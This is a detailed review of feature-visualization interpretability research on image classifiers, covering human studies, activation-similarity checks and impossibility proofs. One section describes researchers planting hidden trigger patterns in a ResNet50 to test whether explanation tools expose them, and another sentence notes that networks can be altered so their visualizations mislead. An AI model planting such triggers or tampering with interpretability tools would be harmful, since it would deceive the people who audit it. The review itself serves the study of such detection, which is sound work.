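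The penalty uses an early layer because pixel differences are a poor guide to how different two images look. For example, the typical pixel difference between a plain grey image with a value of 0.50 and another with a value of 0.54 is 0.04. An image with stripes that alternate between the two values differs from either by only about 0.03. Yet people notice the stripes and can't tell the plain images apart. A penalty on pixel differences would therefore let the program cover the background with faint patterns. Early layers respond strongly to edges, so a penalty there discourages these patterns.

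The result can still mislead. When the team asked for more "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the program drew bus-like features, although "school bus" was one of the classes the iguana counted most strongly against. Conversely, the program may change nothing if a photograph already shows exactly what the channel responds to.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore use an attribution map as a mask, so that changes are visible only where the original photograph contributed to the response. They scale the map using values from many photographs. For example, if they hid everything below 2 and fully showed everything above 6, a region with an attribution of 5 would be 75% visible. Scaling each map separately would make the strongest region in every photograph fully visible, even in a photograph that hardly activated the channel.

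They also applied the randomisation test, using a photograph of a junco and four bird classes. As they randomised more layers, the pictures stopped turning into the intended birds, changed in seemingly random directions instead, and eventually did not change at all. This counts as a pass, though the evidence is a few pictures judged by eye.

Their test on people used 50 channels from one layer of InceptionV1. For each channel, the dataset example was the crop that activated it most. They also chose a second crop that activated the channel strongly but that the network represented very differently. Participants saw the dataset example, the accentuated version of the second crop, or nothing. Participants had to pick which of two further crops, both similar to the second crop, activated the channel.

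People scored 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with the dataset example and 58.4% with the accentuated crop. The team reports that the accentuated crops were significantly better than the dataset examples (p = 0.021). The standard errors it gives, about 5 points, are what one gets by counting a single answer from each of the roughly 98 people in a group, and they seem too large for a 2.5-point difference to be significant. If everyone answered all 50 trials, the standard error is nearer 0.7 points, which fits the reported significance.

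The difference is probably real, but it is only 2.5 points, in a task designed for cases where the best dataset example is a bad guide. The task also used a single example, while most of the earlier experiments showed people nine photographs. Accentuation may help explain a surprising response to one photograph, but these results don't show that it is better than photographs for learning what a channel responds to in general.

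### Looking for planted patterns

Nobody knows for certain what most channels detect, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is correct. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training a ResNet50 to associate 12 known patterns with unrelated classes. They then checked whether explanation methods could reveal the patterns.

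Four of the patterns were small patches pasted into an image, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which the network learned to label as a cicada.

To test attribution methods, the team used 16 of them to make maps for 100 photographs with a patch pasted in, then measured how well each map matched the patch's true position. Most methods barely beat an edge detector, if at all. Five did modestly better on average, and only occlusion beat it consistently. But occlusion is known to be unreliable for very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together.

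The other methods had to produce pictures of the patterns without using any photograph that contained them. For each pattern, people saw ten pictures and chose from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people tested each method. Seven methods, including four versions of feature visualization, came from earlier work, and the team developed two more.

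Feature visualization with the standard Fourier method was among the worst methods and gave no convincing sign of success. But visualizing the class unit was among the best methods when a small pattern-generating network generated the image instead. Both versions visualized the same unit in the same network, so whether people could see the pattern depended on how the image was built.

Visualizing inner units didn't work well, and people did worse with these pictures than with pictures of the class unit. Casper and colleagues chose the inner units by doubling the activation of each unit in the second-last layer and taking the ten that most raised the target class's score. They think people did worse because the network recognises a pattern through many units together, while each of those units also responds to unrelated things. If so, accurate pictures of single channels may still explain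 the network's behaviour poorly.

The other successful methods search for a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into different photographs, so the search itself tests whether the patch works in real photographs and not just in an image made for the purpose. But people using the best method got the right answer only 49% of the time, and none of the methods revealed the styles.

Casper and colleagues provide good evidence that attribution methods and methods that create images both often fail, but much weaker evidence about which is better. They conclude that the methods that create images do "more with less" than attribution, which is true in that these methods needed no photographs of the patterns. But a computer scored the attribution maps on how well they matched a region, while people scored the synthetic images on whether they could name the pattern. A map that traced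 only the outline of a smiley face would score badly, although a person might recognise the face immediately.

The team also notes that networks tend to learn planted patterns unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. Because the patterns affect classes, finding them would not show that a method correctly explains what a channel responds to.

A follow-up competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), invited researchers to beat the 49% and to find four more objects known only to the organisers. An improved method for generating patches set a new record, and its developers also identified all four objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Another contestant identified all four with a method that measures how sensitive a class is to concepts described in words and makes no pictures.

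One entry, Prototype Generation, was a form of activation maximisation with only weak regularisation. Its developers identified three of the four objects and mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree. They first maximised the class score in the usual way, but the stronger features the network had learned for the class tended to obscure the planted patterns. They changed the objective, but Casper and colleagues report that the problem was still visible in the results. The styles remained very hard to identify with any method.

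## Does the network process these images as it processes photographs?

Most of the tests so far measured what people can learn from a picture. In 2024, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a check that needs no human participants. If a feature visualization explains how a network recognises cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. If it activates different units, those units produce the same response but may play no part in recognising real cats.

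### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check requires units whose meaning is known, and nobody is certain what most channels in the middle of a network detect. The team therefore used class units from the last layer of InceptionV1, where the training labels determine what each unit should detect. They picked ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualizations of each with the 2017 method. They then compared the activations that the visualizations and photographs produced in the network's 138 layers and sub-layers, leaving out photographs that the network had misclassified.

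Their main measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the activations and compares only their order, from weakest to strongest. If no two activations in a list are equal, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of activations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of activation $i$. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

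Suppose a layer has five units, which respond to fur, ears, eyes, grass and wheels. One photograph of a cat gives activations of 9, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and another gives 7, 3, 5, 1 and 0. When the units are ranked by activation, only ears and eyes swap places between the two photographs. Each moves by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

A correlation is hard to interpret by itself, because even a cat and an aeroplane may both appear against a blue sky. The team therefore used two baselines, the average similarity between photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$) and between photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$). If $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, the normalised score is

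$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If the similarity were 0.6 between photographs of the same class, 0.2 between photographs of different classes, and 0.24 between visualizations and photographs of their class, the score would be (0.24 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.1. The visualizations would then resemble photographs of their class only slightly more than photographs of other classes do.

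Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team used ten classes and a sample of the possible pairs. For cosine similarity, which is much faster to calculate, they used every pair from those classes.

### Near zero for two thirds of the network

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats had about as much in common with visualizations of cats as with photographs of pizzas. It rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, which uses the activations themselves instead of their ranks, gave the same result.

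The late rise is only mildly reassuring. The optimisation targeted a class unit, which takes its input from the last layers, so we would expect some agreement there regardless of how the image activated the unit. Geirhos and colleagues also note that similar activations in late layers can result from different paths through the network.

Normalisation can exaggerate small differences. If a layer's baselines are 0.22 and 0.20, a visualization with a similarity of 0.21 scores 0.5, and one with 0.19 scores −0.5. The team left out layers whose baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers. They also plotted the raw correlations, which show how far apart the baselines are. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact layer where the rise begins.

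Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations become misleading while its accuracy barely changes, but the InceptionV1 used in this check had not been altered.

### Are the images just unfamiliar?

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail simply because they differ from the images the network normally receives. To test this, the team recalculated both baselines with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes.

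Inside the network, photographs of the same class in these datasets were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. If unfamiliarity alone explained the visualizations' low scores, these photographs should also have had little in common. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an ordinary shift in the data isn't enough to explain the result, though they accept that visualizations may be far more unusual than either dataset.

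Both datasets consist of photographs with ordinary lighting and layouts. A better comparison would use line drawings, or animals cut out and placed on a grey background. If a clear drawing of a cat also scored near 0 in the early layers, a low score would be weak evidence that a picture is uninformative.

### Should a picture of one feature resemble a whole photograph?

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". In the abstract, they make the weaker claim that their results cast doubt on whether it can. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a good visualization could get a low score.

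Suppose that photographs of one species of fish all show water, but the class unit responds only to the fish. The average similarity is 0.6 between photographs of this class and 0.2 between photographs of different classes. The water contributes 0.3 of this 0.4 difference and the fish contributes 0.1. A perfect picture of the fish without water would have a similarity of about 0.3 to the photographs and a score of only 0.25. According to the 2017 article, optimisation should leave out the water, but doing so lowers the score here.

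The layout of an image also affects the comparison, because the check compares activations position by position. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 activations, from 64 channels at 112×112 positions. Suppose a fur channel's activations at four positions are 9, 6, 2 and 1 when a cat is on the left, and 2, 1, 9 and 6 when the cat is on the right. The channel's average is 4.5 in both cases, but the rank correlation between the two sets of activations is −0.6.

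Photographs of one class often have similar layouts, such as an animal in the middle with grass below, while visualizations tend to repeat a pattern across the whole image. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect differences in layout rather than content. Later layers have fewer positions, so this effect should shrink with depth, which could account for part of the rise in scores. Comparing each channel's average across positions would show how much of the rise it explains.

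The check also weights all units equally, whether or not they matter for the class. Görgün and colleagues show that in a ResNet50 block before a unit that detects ears, one channel was highly active on the ears and another on the background, but only the first was relevant to the ear unit. Multiplying each activation by its relevance, as VITAL does before matching distributions, would bring the check closer to testing whether visualizations and photographs activate a unit for the same reasons.

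Even then, it would not compare the connections a response passes through. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) makes this comparison for classes in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. For each class, it extracts a circuit, a set of connections that carries out the computation. It then scores the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 would score 50/150, or 0.33.

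Circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. But when the researchers extracted a circuit for the same class several times, the circuits shared a core of connections and differed in the rest. The network may have no single path for "dog" against which to check a visualization, so a comparison of connections would also need baselines.

These objections are strongest for the early layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may have different low-level features from a photograph. Their criticism is about the lack of similarity in later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and other complex features. A picture that isolated a cat's face should activate detectors for eyes and ears more than a photograph of a pizza does. Scores near 0 in the middle layers are therefore good evidence that something is wrong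 with these class visualizations, even if backgrounds and layout partly explain the low scores.

But the pictures can carry some information about how a network responds to photographs. In the forced-choice test by Borowski and colleagues, even a single synthetic image helped people do better than chance. This doesn't contradict the results of the check, because the participants were judging hidden channels, not class units. It is still evidence against taking "does not explain" to mean "is uninformative" for feature visualizations in general.

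### Activations that no photograph produces

Visualizations also usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The difference was tenfold in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, and Geirhos and colleagues report a large one in ResNet50.

The processing check can't detect this, because multiplying every activation by ten changes none of its three similarity measures. In the five-unit example, a visualization that produced activations of 90, 60, 40, 20 and 0 would have a rank correlation of 1 with the first photograph.

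Extreme activations are a problem because their cause may differ from what drives the unit's responses to photographs. Suppose a unit's activation is the amount of fur plus a tenth of the amount of speckle. In photographs, fur reaches at most 10 and speckle at most 1, so the highest possible activation is 10.1, and speckle contributes about 1% of it. If an optimiser keeps fur at 10 and raises speckle to 500, the activation is 60, and speckle contributes 83% of it. Speckle causes most of the response to the synthetic image but has almost no influence on the unit's responses to photographs.

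The gap isn't universal, as the weak activations from standard images in Görgün and colleagues' comparison showed. It also depends on the network. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, Geirhos and colleagues found that the two ranges were closer together, and for some units a photograph produced slightly higher activation than the visualizations. This fits Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that synthetic images from such a network help people more.

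### From class units to hidden channels

People mostly use feature visualizations to study channels in the middle of a network, which the check did not cover. Results for those channels are hard to predict because the late rise has at least two possible explanations.

The optimiser may make the layers just before its target resemble their usual state. If so, a hidden channel's visualization should also become more similar to photographs in the last few layers before that channel. Alternatively, the improvement may depend on something particular to InceptionV1's late layers, in which case visualizations of channels in the middle layers might never become similar to photographs. Running the check on channels at several depths would help distinguish these explanations.

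Early channels might give better results than class units because they detect simpler things and their visualizations need less regularisation. Cammarata and colleagues' long study of 3b:379 also supports the obvious reading of that channel's visualization. Poor results for ten classes therefore can't show that visualizations of hidden channels are generally wrong.

Hidden channels are harder to check because they have no labels that define a group of similar photographs. A researcher could use the photographs that activate the channel most, cropped to the area the channel responds to, but this would work badly for a polysemantic channel.

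Suppose half of a channel's top photographs show cats and half show cars. Two photographs of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.2, so the average similarity within the group is about 0.4. A visualization that resembled the cats as closely as they resemble each other would also average 0.4 across the group. If the similarity to unrelated photographs is 0.2, the visualization gets a perfect score of 1, even though it leaves out half of what the channel responds to.

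### What would a high score show?

Geirhos and colleagues say that passing their check is necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be trustworthy. They imagine a dataset in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that detects only grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but lead people to think the unit detects cows. Dataset examples always pass because they are photographs, even when they suggest the wrong cause, as the clocks do for 3b:379. The example of the fish without water suggests that a high score isn't strictly necessary either, at least in the early layers.

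The team recommended the check to developers of new visualization methods. *Feature Accentuation* reports using it, also on InceptionV1, with Pearson correlation and 50 classes. Conventional visualizations again did badly. The researchers then took 1,751 correctly classified photographs, exaggerated each one towards its own class, and compared the results with other photographs of that class. With a moderate penalty on changes in an early layer, the exaggerated images were more similar to the photographs than the photographs were to each other.

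The starting point accounts for much of this success. The scale is defined so that an unaltered photograph of the class scores 1 on average. The penalty then keeps the early activations close to a photograph's. When the researchers removed the penalty, the images moved away from photographs and towards ordinary feature visualizations. A very strong penalty kept the similarity high in early layers but reduced it in later ones.

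An image can also score above 1 just by lacking the peculiarities of individual photographs. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an independent pattern of its own, and the common pattern accounts for a share $c$ of the variance. The Pearson correlation between two photographs is then $c$, but the correlation between a photograph and an image with only the common pattern is $\sqrt{c}$. If $c$ is 0.36, these correlations are 0.36 and 0.6. With a baseline of 0 for different classes, the image with only the common pattern scores 0.6/0.36, or about 1.67. That pattern may still include background shared by the photographs, such as the grass in pictures of cows.

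Some evidence for newer methods and architectures comes from single layers. Görgün and colleagues mapped photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds by their activations in ResNet50's second-last layer. The standard Fourier images all fell at one point, away from the photographs, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters. Such maps can distort distances, however, and VITAL's images had been optimised to match activations in the last block. DeepInversion's images also fell in the right clusters, although the team found it hard to recognise a dog in them. An image can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs in a late layer without being much use to a person.

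The team also calculated the distance between visualizations and photographs in one late layer of each of five networks, including two vision transformers. In all five, VITAL's images were closer to the photographs than the standard visualizations were. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to InceptionV1, but the distance doesn't measure how earlier layers process the images.

Images from methods that use generative models, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, should pass the full check more easily because they look more like photographs. But if such a method produced an image of a cow on grass for a grass detector, that image would also score high.

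## What can be proved from a unit's maximum alone?

The processing check covered one network and one way of making the images, so a better method might pass it. In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues ask a more general question. If the optimisation found the image that activates a unit most, out of all possible images, what would that guarantee about the unit's response to any other image?

Knowing a unit's maximum provably guarantees almost nothing about how it responds to other inputs, unless we already know a lot about the unit. The proof is short but easy to overinterpret.

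### Pictures, decoders and the halfway guess

In the theory, a unit is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns an activation, and both pixel values and activations run from 0 to 1. Its feature visualization consists of four things:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

Here $x_{\max}$ is the image with the highest activation and $f_{\max}$ is that activation, while $x_{\min}$ is the image with the lowest activation and $f_{\min}$ is that activation. In practice, most people have less information than this. They often see only the highly activating images, and the optimiser may have stopped well short of the true maximum.

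A decoder is any rule that turns these four things into a predicted activation for every possible image. It could be a formula, a program or a person looking at the pictures, and the theory sets no limit on how sophisticated it can be. Its error is the largest gap between predicted and true activation across all images.

One guess is always fairly safe. If a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, predicting 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.3. In general,

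$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min}+f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This is Proposition 1 in the paper. The guess is based on the two activation values and not on either picture, so in this theory the pictures are useful only if they let a decoder guarantee a smaller error.

### Two units with the same visualization

Suppose an image has a single pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Units A and B both output 0 for black and 1 for white, and both outputs rise as the pixel gets brighter. At mid-grey, however, unit A outputs 0.02 and unit B outputs 0.98.

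The two units have the same visualization, which is a black pixel with an activation of 0 and a white pixel with an activation of 1. A decoder therefore has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5 for mid-grey, it's wrong by 0.48 for each unit. Any other prediction has a larger error for at least one unit, so every decoder is wrong by at least 0.48 for one of them.

The general proof works the same way. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ have the same visualization and the decoder predicts $g$ for both, then

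$$|f_1(x)-f_2(x)| \le |f_1(x)-g(x)| + |g(x)-f_2(x)|,$$

so one of the two errors on the right must be at least half the gap on the left. To show that a class of functions allows no useful guarantee, it's enough to find two functions in it that share a visualization and are far apart somewhere. In the pair that Geirhos and colleagues use, one function stays at its minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and then rises. The other rises straight away and is at its maximum from halfway onwards. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range.

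Those functions have flat stretches, so each reaches its maximum or minimum at many points, and the proof assumes that the visualization shows the same points for both functions. Units A and B give nearly the same bound without this complication, because each has only one highest and one lowest point.

Theorem 1 covers whole classes of functions. For any decoder and any unit $f$ in such a class, the class contains another unit with the same visualization for which the decoder's error is at least half the range. No decoder can therefore guarantee a smaller error than guessing the middle of the range.

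Theorem 2 concerns the easier task of telling whether an activation is nearer the unit's maximum or its minimum. The same kind of pair shows that success can't be guaranteed here either. At mid-grey, unit A is close to its minimum and unit B is close to its maximum, so a decoder that is right about one is wrong about the other.

Similar results hold when we average the error over all images instead of counting only the worst one. We could change unit A so that it stays below 0.02 until the brightness reaches 0.98, and unit B so that it stays above 0.98 once the brightness reaches 0.02. The two units then differ by at least 0.96 over 96% of the brightness range, so any decoder's average error is at least 0.46 for at least one of them.

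### Which functions does this cover?

Knowing more about a unit could narrow down the possibilities. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go through a series of assumptions about $f$.

| What we know about the function | Can we predict its value, even approximately? | Can we tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
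| It is a neural network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

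"Yes" means that a decoder can recover every function in the class exactly. "No" means that there is no guarantee for the class as a whole, apart from special cases such as constant functions, though some predictions may still be correct.

The rows for neural networks follow from the one for linear pieces, because a large enough network can reproduce any such function exactly. In the row for trained networks, "trained" means that the network has the lowest possible average error on some distribution of data, and Geirhos and colleagues choose that distribution to fit the function they need. It spreads the inputs evenly over all possible images, nearly all of which are noise, and gives each image a random label with a probability set by the function. The result shows that training by itself guarantees nothing, but not that training on photographs would ever produce the misleading unit.

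Convex functions never rise above the straight line between any two points on their graph, which excludes unit B. The proof for convex functions guarantees only that a decoder's error on some function will be at least a quarter of the range, but a simple example gives a larger error. Both $x$ and $x^{20}$ are convex and run from 0 to 1, and at $x = 0.9$ they are 0.90 and about 0.12. Any decoder is therefore off by at least about 0.39 on one of them.

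### Even linear functions can look the same

If a unit is a linear function of one input, a visualization that shows its minimum and maximum determines the whole function, but this isn't true with two inputs. Suppose one unit computes $0.9a + 0.1b$ from the brightness of two pixels, and another computes $0.1a + 0.9b$. Both have a minimum of 0, when both pixels are black, and a maximum of 1, when both are white. But when only the first pixel is white, at $(1, 0)$, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. Any single prediction of this activation from the minimum and maximum is therefore off by at least 0.4 for one of the units.

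Both units' visualizations show two white pixels, although one unit depends almost entirely on the first pixel and the other on the second. The toy edge filter from earlier has the same problem. Its visualization has a black column and a white column, and would look the same if the weights were −0.5 and +2 instead of −1 and +1.

Geirhos and colleagues use the mirror image of this pair, with the minimum at $(0, 1)$ and the maximum at $(1, 0)$. They also claim in their proof that a linear function can always be recovered if its minimum is at $(0, 0)$. The pair above disproves this, but their conclusion that linear functions of two inputs can share a visualization still holds.

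The ambiguity comes from limiting each pixel separately. Erhan and colleagues limited the overall size of the image instead, which removes the ambiguity for linear functions. If $a^2 + b^2$ must equal 1, the best image is about $(0.99, 0.11)$ for the first unit and $(0.11, 0.99)$ for the second, so each image shows its unit's weights.

A penalty on brightness can do the same. The maximum of $0.9a + 0.1b - \tfrac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ is at $(0.9, 0.1)$, which are the unit's weights. Regularisation can distort a picture, but here it makes the picture more informative. This works only because we already know the unit is linear.

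### Does it help to know how fast a unit can change?

The most interesting row in the table covers $L$-Lipschitz functions, which change no faster than a known rate $L$. For example, if each pixel changes by at most 0.1, the activation changes by at most $0.1L$.

Consider the single pixel again, with activations that run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The rate $L$ must be at least 1, or the activation couldn't get from 0 to 1. If it is exactly 1, the function must be a straight line, and we know it completely. If $L$ is 1.2, the activation at mid-grey must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.1. If $L$ is 2, the activation at mid-grey can be anything from 0 to 1, and the guarantee is gone. In general, Geirhos and colleagues prove that there is no guarantee once

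$$2\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min}) \le L\,|x_{\max}-x_{\min}|.$$

They state this theorem for functions of one input and note that it extends to more. The impossibility result does extend, but the table's positive result, "only for small $L$", doesn't. The two linear units in the previous example both have an $L$ of 1, the smallest possible value for a function that runs from 0 to 1 on these inputs, yet they give 0.9 and 0.1 at $(1, 0)$. That image differs from the all-black image by 1 in one pixel and from the all-white image by 1 in the other, so limiting the rate of change to 1 still allows any response from 0 to 1. Real images have many thousands of pixel values, so the table is a little too optimistic for them.

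### Worst cases and trained networks

A guarantee for a class fails if the class contains even one misleading pair of functions. The class of neural networks contains every network with every possible setting of its weights, but the channels people study come from networks trained on photographs. The main objection to the theory is that misleading functions may hardly ever occur in such networks.

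Geirhos and colleagues argue that they aren't relying on contrived functions that training would never produce, because their counterexamples are very simple functions and there are many of them. That's a fair answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but a function with a simple graph isn't necessarily a likely one for a channel of InceptionV1. They leave open how often training on real data produces misleading units, because answering that would require a detailed understanding of which networks training tends to find.

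People score above chance when they use feature visualizations to predict responses, which is consistent with the theory. Suppose someone uses visualizations to predict the responses of 100 channels and gets 80 right. For each of those 80, there is some function with the same visualization that this person would get wrong, but the theory doesn't imply that any trained network contains such a function. Geirhos and colleagues write that an observer who does well on one function does badly on another, but this matters only if the observer encounters the other function. They also point out that the experiments were easier than the task in the theory because they used extreme test photographs.

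The paper is inconsistent about how much it has proved. The theory section begins with the claim that visualizations based on maximally activating images "won't be able to reliably describe a model's behavior". The conclusion makes the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee their reliability without strong assumptions about the network. The proofs support only the weaker claim. Experiments are needed to measure how often the visualizations mislead people about real channels.

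The theory establishes that a visualization alone can't show whether it is misleading. Units A and B have identical visualizations, so studying the black and white pixels for longer won't tell them apart. We can trust a reading only if we know something else about that channel or about channels in networks of that kind. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualization for exploring and generating hypotheses rather than for confirming them. This is good advice even if misleading units are rare.

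The same reasoning applies to dataset examples. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, although photographs did better in most of the experiments with people.

### Are more linear units easier to read?

Geirhos and colleagues take their theory to predict that simpler units should be easier to interpret from a feature visualization. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't strictly follow, since the table's entry is "no" even for linear functions of two inputs. They tested the prediction on 84 units from InceptionV1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had already measured how well people could interpret them.

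One experiment started from the 20 photographs that activated each unit most and optimised each photograph for 512 steps, recording the gradient's direction at every step. A linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so the angle between successive gradients is 0. Larger angles mean the unit is less linear along the path.

People tended to do better on units with smaller angles at the very start of the path (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation weakened as the researchers included more steps. They also measured how far each path strayed from a straight line between its first and last images, but this was unrelated to how well people did (r = 0.02, p = 0.86).

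The researchers rightly call this evidence very preliminary. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks. It is also the best result from two measures and many possible path lengths, so it may be partly due to chance. A better test, which the researchers suggest as future work, would be to train networks to be more linear and see whether people find their units easier to interpret.

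### What other knowledge could restore a guarantee?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later asked a similar question, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, about methods that explain a single prediction, such as reporting the gradient at one input. They don't cover feature visualization, but their definition of a useful explanation applies to it quite naturally.

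They start with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that are plausible given what we already know. An explanation is informative if it makes the remaining set less complex, and they measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

The $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs, and each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This quantity, the Rademacher complexity, is high if, for almost any labels, the set contains a function that fits them.

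Suppose we know only that a unit is continuous, with activations somewhere between 0 and 1. The set of such units has complexity 0.5. If we learn that the activations actually run from 0.2 to 0.8, the complexity falls to 0.3. If we also learn which image produces the 0.8, it stays at 0.3, because the random inputs will almost never include that exact image and a continuous function can drop arbitrarily steeply around it. By this definition, the activation values are informative but the image adds nothing to them, which matches the result for the halfway guess.

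More pictures wouldn't help. Günther and colleagues note that if each of several explanations is uninformative, the whole collection is too.

Explanations can be informative under additional assumptions. For a gradient at one input to be informative about nearby inputs, we need to know that the gradient changes slowly between them. Knowing only that the function never changes quickly isn't enough. The person providing the explanation can also supply this information by stating how much the gradient varies within a given distance of the input. Accurate image classifiers with low curvature already exist, so such assumptions could hold for real networks.

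A limit $L$ on the rate of change would make a feature visualization informative about images close to it, but those might not include any photographs. Suppose that altering each pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, a change that people would barely notice, can change a unit's activation by a tenth of its range. Then $L$ is at least 6.4 times the activation range. We could guarantee that the activation stays above the halfway mark only for images in which no pixel differs from the visualization by more than 0.078 of the brightness range, or about 20 of the 255 levels. Photographs differ from a typical feature visualization by far more than that.

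Adversarial training should reduce $L$, which fits the finding that people do better with synthetic images from an adversarially trained network. But $L$ would have to be very much smaller before the guarantee covered photographs.

Some explanations are informative without any such assumption, because they describe a whole region instead of one point. Günther and colleagues give the example of a rule such as "if the first input is above 0.5, the prediction is always yes", which is informative even if the function could be an arbitrarily complicated decision tree. But by their definition, a rule with any exceptions, even for 1% of the inputs it covers, is not informative about such a function. Most people would be happy with a rule that is right 99% of the time, so an explanation can fail this test and still be very useful.

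The search for a maximum can't establish that nearly every photograph with a curve at a particular angle strongly activates a channel, because the search only covers the images along its own path. Someone would have to test that claim on many photographs with such curves and many without them.

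## How can a reader tell whether an interpretation of a channel is right?

A reader can't tell from a feature visualization alone whether it is misleading, so they need another way to check their interpretation. How intuitive the picture seems is a poor test, and participants in Borowski and colleagues' study disagreed widely about how intuitive the pictures were.

### Confidence and accuracy

In their main study, Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. Two of the networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which serve as a starting point for many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

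For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap of each photograph. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

To score a click, the researchers made a heatmap of the new photograph and worked out what share $p$ of its pixels had a lower value than the chosen one. They compared this with $p_\mu$, the share of pixels below the heatmap's average value:

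$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 70% of the pixels are below the average, a click on a pixel that ranks above 85% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one that ranks above 35% scores 0.25. The team meant 0.5 to be the score for guessing, but random clicks in this example would average 0.4, so scores are only roughly comparable between features.

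A description's "plausibility" is its similarity, as computed by CLIP, to crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Network | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
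| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. On pointing, SigLIP was only 0.4 points ahead of DINOv2 and fell to last when the team rescored the same clicks with a different attribution method, but DINOv2 stayed well below ViT-B with both methods. Confidence still had weak positive correlations with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

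Participants saw all three kinds of image together, so the study can't show which kind misled them or how well people would do with visualizations alone.

The scores for descriptions would also miss an important kind of mistake. Someone who described the curve detector 3b:379 as a clock detector would score high on plausibility, because many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks. Agreement would be high too, because other people would probably make the same mistake. The pointing task could expose the mistake, but only with a new photograph containing a suitable curve that isn't part of a clock.

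### A pattern that changes with the dataset

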